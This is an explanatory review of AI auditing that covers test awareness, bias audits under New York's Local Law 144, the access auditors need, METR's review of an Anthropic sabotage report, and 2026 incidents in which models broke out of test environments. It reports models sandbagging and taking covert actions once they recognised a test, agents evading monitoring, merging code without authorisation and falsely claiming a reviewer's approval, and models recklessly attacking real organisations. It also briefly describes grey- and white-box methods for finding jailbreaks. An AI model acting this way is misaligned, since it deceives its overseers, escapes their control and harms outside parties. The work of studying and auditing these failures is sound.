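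A model may misbehave even when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no significant net change in o3's rate of misaligned actions during capabilities training in a test that tempted it to misreport its answers to a safety board, although its reasoning about graders and oversight increased. In another test, the model learned that a high score would lead to an undesirable consequence, such as not being deployed. Between capabilities training and release, reasoning about graders and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples in this test, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a similar example from Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed.

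These results make it unlikely that all current models feign good behaviour whenever they detect a test. They are less informative about a future model that tries to deceive its testers. A commenter on *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that people run many safety tests because they can't assume that a model won't behave strategically. Such a test has to work on a deceptive model, and evidence that today's models mostly misread tests doesn't show that it would.

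### Gaps that don't depend on recognition

A test that doesn't resemble real use can mispredict behaviour even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured such a gap between conversation and robot control. Each of the 11 tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, an operator asks the robot to put away everything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals. Alt ran every task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and in each setting gave the model the information that revealed the danger. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm.

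The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. In chat, DeepSeek's model was as safe as OpenAI's, so a buyer who compared only their chat results would have had no warning of the increase in DeepSeek's.

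In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the danger before going ahead, so ignorance of the danger explains only some of the unsafe behaviour. Models were also about twice as likely to give in to an operator's insistence when controlling a robot as in chat. The study is small and its most realistic setting is still a simulation, so the rates may differ with real robots. But the common assumption that a model which talks safely will act safely failed badly for half of the models tested.

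### When an auditor can correct the result

An audit can still be useful even if the model often recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of tests and recognises 43% of them. At worst, it broke no rules in the tests it recognised, so all of its failures came from the other 57%, and its failure rate in those was 1% divided by 0.57, or about 1.8%. If those tests resemble real use, the auditor can report 1.8% as a cautious estimate. If the model recognised 95% of the tests, the same calculation would give 20%, which is probably too high to be useful.

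This correction requires the auditor to know which tests the model recognised, which is difficult when the model doesn't mention its suspicions. The unrecognised tests must also cover the behaviour in question. A model might overlook every routine test but recognise every test that offers it a chance to escape oversight. The auditor would then have no unrecognised tests of the behaviour that matters most. If the model always behaved well in the tests it recognised, Bayes' rule implies that running more of them would add no evidence.

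An auditor also cannot assume that a correction for one model will work for another. Nayan and colleagues measured how well models detect tests, how much the models' behaviour changes and how far researchers can control the effect, and found that only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A single awareness score, such as the share of transcripts that mention a test, is therefore a poor guide to how much the results need correcting.

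### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make recognition less likely by designing tests that resemble real work. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when they met a danger straight away, so Alt had them start with one or two harmless tasks. Adding detail may not be enough if the task itself makes little sense. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was.

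Real failures are a good source of plausible tasks. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This link between test results and behaviour in use is better evidence for a test than a low rate of stated awareness. But tests built from past incidents are likely to miss new kinds of failure.

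Existing tests may also become easier to recognise as models improve. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI observed on 3 December 2026 that each new generation of its models shows more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore treats fixed tests as one source of evidence among several, including monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Reading internal states

If auditors could detect recognition inside a model, they could separate the tests it recognised from the ones it didn't, as the correction requires. Checking such a method is hard because nobody knows for certain which tests a model has recognised. To make recognition visible, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The sign mostly worked as intended. On one set of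 harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers, and in 94% when the instructions included a statement that the model was being evaluated.

They then tried three families of methods for reading activations, without supplying the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear. This may be partly because they developed the methods on the original model and then applied them to the retrained one. The sign is also an imperfect label, since it appeared in about 15% of answers to real users' messages, although some of those users may have been testing the model. Anthropic's method differs because an investigator reviews each transcript, so this result doesn't refute the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2. It does give outsiders a reason to ask how often Anthropic's method is right when the answer is known.

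Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* showed that increasing or reducing this awareness in open-weight models changes their behaviour on safety tasks. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the effects in that study differed between models in direction as well as size.

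Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may be too crude if that awareness has several forms. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its output mentioned a possible test of its ability to follow instructions than when it mentioned a possible test of its limits. An intervention that reduced one form of awareness more than the other could therefore change the results even if overall awareness fell.

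### Evidence from real use

Models seem to think about tests much less during real use, so data from real use avoid much of the problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched recent traffic for reasoning about graders or oversight. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT. The search could find only reasoning that the models wrote down.

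A developer can use such data before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations, has the new model continue them and checks the results for bad behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, and later compared them with the actual rates. The predictions were informative, and more accurate than predictions based on conversations chosen for being adversarial. The simulated conversations also came much closer than traditional tests to matching the level of test awareness seen in real use.

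The method works less well when the model uses tools, because the simulation has to invent convincing tool responses. The method also covers only problems common enough to show up in current traffic. A catastrophe that might occur once in a billion uses probably won't be in the sample, and people may give a more capable model tasks they never gave its predecessor.

Outside auditors can seldom use this method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't see users' private conversations. The remedy that best avoids evaluation awareness may thus leave auditors more dependent on the developer, though they can do some of the work with public data. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce analysed 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and its own traffic. It found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting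 success, each in around 2% of sessions. In some cases, an agent merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation or falsely reported that a reviewer had approved them.

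## Who audits, with what access and with what consequence

Outside auditors depend on the developer for data from real use. The developer often also chooses the auditor, controls what the auditor can see and decides what to do about the findings. An audit can bind the developer only if the auditor is independent and has enough access to support a conclusion, and if failing the audit has a consequence.

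New York City's law on hiring software is a test of all three conditions. Researchers found few published audits, and the city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. Yet this ought to be an easy case, because the law concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups, which an auditor can count.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law covers software that helps employers screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DCWP began enforcing the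 law on 5 July 2023.

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 200 White applicants (25%) and 20 of 120 Black applicants (16.7%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 16.7 divided by 25, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation.

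Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied and can keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might prompt a lawsuit or a federal investigation. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason not to publish it.

The employer also decides whether the law covers its software. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers lease the same ranking software, and one gives the ranking more weight than anything else while the other gives equal weight to the ranking and an interview. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant has no way to tell which employer is which.

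*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Others may have commissioned an audit and withheld the result, or posted it where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

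Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with lower ratios may not have published theirs. Not publishing may be cheaper, since the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Those cases are unproven, but the difference suggests that DCWP's reviews missed a lot.

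The Comptroller also found that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that only 12 calls were made and three reached the right place, so the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would matter, because the city relied on complaints to find violations. The same post reports only two complaints in two years. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

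Local Law 144 therefore only partly meets the three conditions. Auditors must have no financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer chooses and pays them. Employers usually lease their tools from vendors, so they and their auditors typically lack access to a tool's inner workings and training data. The law penalises employers for skipping the audit, but not for using a tool that performs badly in the audit.

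### Who has to prove what

The city's rules require auditors to use enough past data for a "statistically significant" result, but don't specify what auditors should presume at the start. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that this presumption determines who bears the burden of proof.

An auditor who presumes that a tool is fair needs strong evidence to conclude otherwise. In the example above, if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap as large as 25% against 16.7% would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, the probability falls to about 1.4%, and the auditor would conclude that the tool favours White applicants. An employer with a biased tool is therefore less likely to be found out if it hands over fewer records.

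The auditor could instead presume that the impact ratio is below 0.8 until the data show otherwise. An employer whose tool selected exactly 25% of each group would then need records of about 330 applicants per group to pass at the 5% level, so it would have a reason to supply more data. Cen and Alur leave the choice to lawmakers, since the right burden of proof may vary by context. They warn that an auditor who presumes fairness can never confirm it with statistical significance. A result that isn't significant may only mean that the auditor had too little data.

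Missing demographic information also reduces the number of records an auditor can use. Auditors in New York are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex, so they leave applicants who don't state it out of that part of the analysis. An employer could have thousands of records and still have too few usable ones.

### What more access adds

Calculating an impact ratio requires little access to the tool. But foundation models raise questions about rare failures and hidden properties, and Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient to answer them. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to guess which of an enormous number of inputs might cause trouble.

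Grey-box access lets an auditor make better-informed guesses. Suppose an auditor is looking for a jailbreak and the model keeps refusing. From the outputs alone, every failed attempt looks the same. An auditor who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words may find that one rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 2%, and can then build on that rewording.

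With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which change to the input would do most to cause a failure. This works especially well for images, because a program can adjust each pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. Words can't be adjusted slightly, so auditors of language models use approximations or alter the model's activations directly. Altering activations can expose a failure even when nobody has found the input that triggers it. Automated white-box attacks also find strings of apparent gibberish that break a model's safeguards and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

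White-box access also lets auditors study what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to flatter a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, while a white-box auditor can test whether its activations differ between the two. If no classifier can predict a user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way, though the auditor must still rule out that the classifiers were too weak.

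An auditor who can fine-tune a model can test what it might do after someone else modifies it, which could happen if the weights leaked or the developer let customers fine-tune it. Researchers have largely removed the safeguards of some language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors to decide what to test and to trace faults to their causes. An auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, for example, knows which biases to look for. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook began around 2017 to give emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021, but an auditor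 who had read the ranking formula could have questioned it much earlier.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access might leak a model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface that withholds the weights, or letting them work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could limit leaks further, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit those employees. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every kind of analysis.

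### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes too little, but argue that every meaningful audit needs it. An auditor can't establish how a model behaves from its training data, training procedure or architecture alone, because very different models can share any one of these. Only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

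Black-box audits also carry fewer risks because they don't expose source code, personal data or weights. Each further kind of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Black-box audits are cheaper too, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the model's design, or use it to compare products from different companies.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access where society needs more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur doubt that auditors can tailor their methods to the inner workings of every AI system. Cen and Alur are probably right that auditors can assess New York's hiring tools from outputs alone, provided they have representative data on applicants. The law concerns a tool's effects on different groups, and an auditor can measure those effects without knowing what causes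 them.

Their argument is weaker for frontier models. They write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, but this isn't true of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. They do list manipulation of audits as a problem for future work.

Developers also have an interest in the outcome. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and warn that weak audits can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

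### Reporting the conditions of an audit

Readers can't judge an audit's result without knowing what the auditor could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors publish this information in a standard form, either as a separate document or as part of a model or system card. An audit card would cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, their access and resources, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

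Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only three covered the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest and contracts, and these mostly described arrangements with people recruited for comparison with the model. None stated when its findings would be out of date, for example after further training. The sample wasn't limited to independent audits, since it included developers' reports on their own models. Disclosure still matters in these reports because readers use them to judge whether a model is safe, and a company testing its own product has the most obvious conflict of interest.

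Governments have done little to improve disclosure in audit reports. Of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reports to disclose auditors' access and resources, and eight called for information on the integrity of the audit process.

A card for a New York bias audit could state who paid the auditor, which months the records cover and how many applicants the auditor left out. This would help readers spot an employer that had supplied too little data. But the card wouldn't oblige the employer to supply more, and the auditor might describe its own work too favourably. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would still struggle to verify what a card discloses.

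### A pilot for evidence from inside models

To narrow the audit gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from model internals to the voluntary testing that some developers already allow. In their example, a developer that claims its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons would supply its refusal rates and three other kinds of evidence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, here to predict whether a prompt asks for such help. In activation patching, researchers replace or disable activations in selected parts of the model to see which ones cause the refusals. The last piece of evidence comes from comparing the model before and after safety training, to check that this training produced the mechanism.

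| Part of the pilot | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Claim | A specified behaviour in a specified context, which the verifier can check on its own test cases |
| Evidence | A probe, a patching experiment and a comparison before and after safety training |
| Thresholds | Minimum results that an independent body sets in advance and the developer can't negotiate down |
| Secure reproduction | The verifier repeats the analysis in a sealed computing environment that protects the weights |
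| Computing budget | A limit agreed in advance, such as one day on a single H100 chip |
| Publication | A public report whether or not the verifier can reproduce the results |

The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it would score a random case with the property higher than a random case without it at least 95% of the time. Disabling the relevant parts of the model would have to change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison would have to show an increase after safety training.

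Seth and Sankarapu base the probe's threshold on a study in which probes separated honest from deceptive answers with scores of 0.96 to 0.999. They also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. The contest supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data.

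The probe and smaller patching experiments can be run today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching isn't yet practical in the sealed environments on models with 405 billion parameters or more. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which developers may not want to share. The pilot would therefore work least well on the models that most concern regulators. Seth and Sankarapu still hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from such a 72-hour audit in its submission under the EU's AI Act.

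Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the pilot might only replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in the model's decisions, and a developer could train a model to do well on the probe. They argue that the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more convincing than any one result. But the developer supplies all three, and the verifier reproduces them with the developer's code, so a mistake in how the developer defined the behaviour could affect all three.

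The pilot's first requirement is a further difficulty because it admits only bounded claims, which a verifier can check on test cases. A developer could claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, but not that it has no unknown hidden objective, because nobody has labelled examples of that objective with which to train or test a probe. A probe built on artificial examples might miss a real hidden objective, and Donnelly and colleagues' failed attempts to predict a hidden sign from activations give reason for caution. The pilot could still provide better evidence for important bounded claims. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments ask developers to prove less if the pilot fails, which would be better than certifying claims that nobody can check.

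### Auditing the whole company

A company can have a well-tested model and still be careless about who can copy its weights, or ignore staff who report a problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover a developer's practices as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

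Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, explain why inspecting the finished model isn't enough. For example, an attacker who tampers with training data may leave no trace that an auditor could notice in the model. They also suggest having developers predict a model's abilities before training it. An auditor could later compare the predictions with the results, a check that can't be done by examining the model alone. Large errors would suggest that the developer understands its methods less well than it thinks.

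Other industries already have audits of this kind. American aviation regulators ask employees how seriously their company takes safety, and the Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results. AI changes faster than either industry, so a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board to maintain audit standards, like the bodies that oversee accounting. They recognise that industry can capture such bodies, so their board would need protection from that.

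Access alone does not guarantee a sound audit. Arthur Andersen had extensive access to Enron's accounts and approved them while earning large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted such conflicts of interest and created a board to oversee auditors. AI auditors have no equivalent overseer, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's conclusions can usually choose another.

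### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

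METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its tests. METR was uncertain about this, partly because the model might have recognised the tests, a concern that had also limited what Apollo could conclude. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different methods for the two models.

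METR also criticised the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had initially said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

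Anthropic gave METR confidential information that an auditor with only black-box access would not have had, and it changed METR's judgement in both directions. Some private answers led METR to drop or downgrade its concerns. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests of whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had flaws, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

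The review was thorough but not fully independent, because the agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. METR disclosed these terms, much as an audit card would require, and intends to move away from agreements that include a general veto.

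The review also came too late to affect the decision to release the model, which had been in public use for weeks. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, in which no major incident had occurred. Anthropic did revise its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, though the arrangement did not oblige the company to do so.

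Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report. METR considered the redactions reasonable overall and found that the hidden information had little influence on its conclusions. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't see the passages.

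## Harm that arises in the system around a model

An auditor with complete access to a model and its developer, far more than METR had, could still miss a harm that arises in a product built around the model. Some critics therefore argue that cards and audits often examine the wrong thing. People rarely use a model on its own. A passenger who complains to an airline's chatbot is dealing with a model, the airline's instructions, its booking records, a safety filter and perhaps a second model that decides which complaints reach a human. These components affect one another, so the chatbot may do things that no component would do alone. Different organisations usually run the components, and none of them sees the whole system. If the critics are right, an accurate card and a clean audit of the model may reveal little about how the airline treats the passenger.

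### The cascade

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the combined effect of such interactions a cascade. Their example is a chatbot that an employer provides to support its staff's mental health. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and the following happens:

1. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
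2. An outside AI service analyses whether this is a mental health crisis and decides that it is.
3. The employer's server receives a crisis intervention plan.
4. An open-weight model uses the plan and the retrieved messages to write a therapeutic reply.
5. The employee gets the reply, and the employer has a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

The employee may only have had a bad afternoon, yet each component arguably did its job. The database found relevant messages, the AI service gave weight to worrying evidence, and the model responded to the crisis described in the plan.

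Nearly all popular open-weight models have a card, but even a perfect card for this model would not have revealed the risk, because the AI service flagged a crisis before the model wrote anything. A card for the service might have helped if it gave the rate of false alarms for remarks combined with someone's work history. But a company that sells the same service to many customers may never have tested that combination.

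The example is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such escalations happen. They do cite earlier evidence that performance can degrade when small AI models work in sequence.

### Why separate tests can miss the problem

A system is modular if people can work out how it will behave by testing its parts separately. Neumann and Singh argue that AI supply chains are often not modular, and borrow a comparison between a salad and a blended soup. A cook can remove one ingredient from the salad but not from the soup, and if the soup tastes wrong, the cause may be a combination of ingredients that are fine on their own.

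Suppose the employer's chatbot had no access to work history at first. The database's owner then gives it access, and the AI service separately lowers the score at which it declares a crisis. The table shows invented results for each version.

| Version of the chatbot | Unnecessary reports per 1,000 ordinary remarks |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| With work history | 5 |
| With the lower threshold | 6 |
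| With both changes | 30 |

Work history alone adds three reports and the lower threshold alone adds four, so separate tests would lead the employer to expect about nine. The real figure is 30 because work history raises the scores of many harmless remarks above the lower threshold, so they count as crises. Each supplier could test its own change, find a few extra reports and reasonably approve it.

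The suppliers are also unlikely to discover the problem afterwards, because each typically sees only the part it manages. The AI service's provider may not know that the service's answer leads to a formal report, and the employer may not know that the provider has changed the service's threshold. In earlier work, Singh and two other researchers called the limit of what an actor can see in such a chain its accountability horizon. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this limit, since the software around the model can remain closed. Even a single prompt may combine the platform's rules, the application developer's instructions, the user's saved preferences and the user's question, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a bad answer.

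Some systems also change while they run. A moderation service may send one post to a team that handles sanctions and let the next one spread widely. AI agents can choose their own tools for each task, so the system an auditor tests in the morning may have different components in the afternoon. When several agents work together, each one's choices can affect what the others do next.

### Tests that reached real systems

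In 2026, several tests of AI models caused harm outside the test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A later search found a fourth.

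All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. They also weren't told which systems were off limits, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

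Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

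These facts seem to fit the wrong-object argument well. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Irregular's tests were also a shared weak point for the industry. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organisations during tests with the firm, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the fault lay in the evaluation supply chain and that the four incidents were not independent model failures.

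But by September Anthropic had changed its view. It judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. It based this partly on rerunning Mythos 5 from points within the incident and altering the evidence the model saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may also have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it.

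A separate incident supports the September view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

### What a card or audit of the model could have shown

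A card or audit of the models alone couldn't have revealed that Irregular's environment had an open connection, or that neither company had noticed. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Someone inspecting the network could have found the fault without knowing anything about Claude.

An audit of the models could, however, have revealed their recklessness. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then rationalised it. But Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of anything so serious. The company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its scope.

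Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be quite different. Still, the Mythos 5 result shows that testing a model can reveal this kind of conduct once somebody thinks of the right situation.

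The incidents also depended on which safeguards surrounded the model. Anthropic found that the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it would have repeated the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. Testing the model or the monitor alone could easily have missed this cascading error.

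The Hugging Face breach also resulted from both model training and staff decisions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A model audit might have exposed that habit, but not the decision to let the evaluation continue.

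The incidents therefore support a weaker version of the argument. The model was worth examining, but so were the network, the instructions, the monitoring and the arrangements between the companies. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff as well as transcripts, so it can look at more than the models.

### The European Commission's response

In August the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Security included whether models run in environments they can't escape,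 so the Commission was already looking beyond the models themselves.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

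The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this exemption covers the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market.

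The people familiar with the Commission's plans disagree, and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research has argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument would help the Commission more with a model that staff already use for their work than with one still in testing. The Commission may have a somewhat better case over Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic later released, than over OpenAI's internal research model. But Anthropic says it regularly runs these tests before release, so it could also invoke the exemption.

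OpenAI has filed an EU incident report about another case, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-release testing. He points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Without similar investigators for AI, the public depends on companies choosing to disclose what went wrong.

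### Testing the whole application

One reply to the wrong-object argument is that auditors can test the finished application. The employer could send its chatbot 1,000 ordinary remarks, count the formal reports that result, and find the 30 unnecessary ones without knowing anything about databases or thresholds. New York's bias audits work similarly, because an impact ratio measures a hiring tool's effect whatever the cause.

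Tests of the model alone also have practical advantages. A developer can test once whether a foundation model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, and every company that builds on the model can use the result. Testing every possible system would take far more work. Ten components that each come in two versions make 1,024 combinations, and sending 1,000 remarks to each would take more than a million conversations. Any update to a component could make some results out of date. Neumann and Singh accept that tests of models are useful, and propose studying cascades to complement them.

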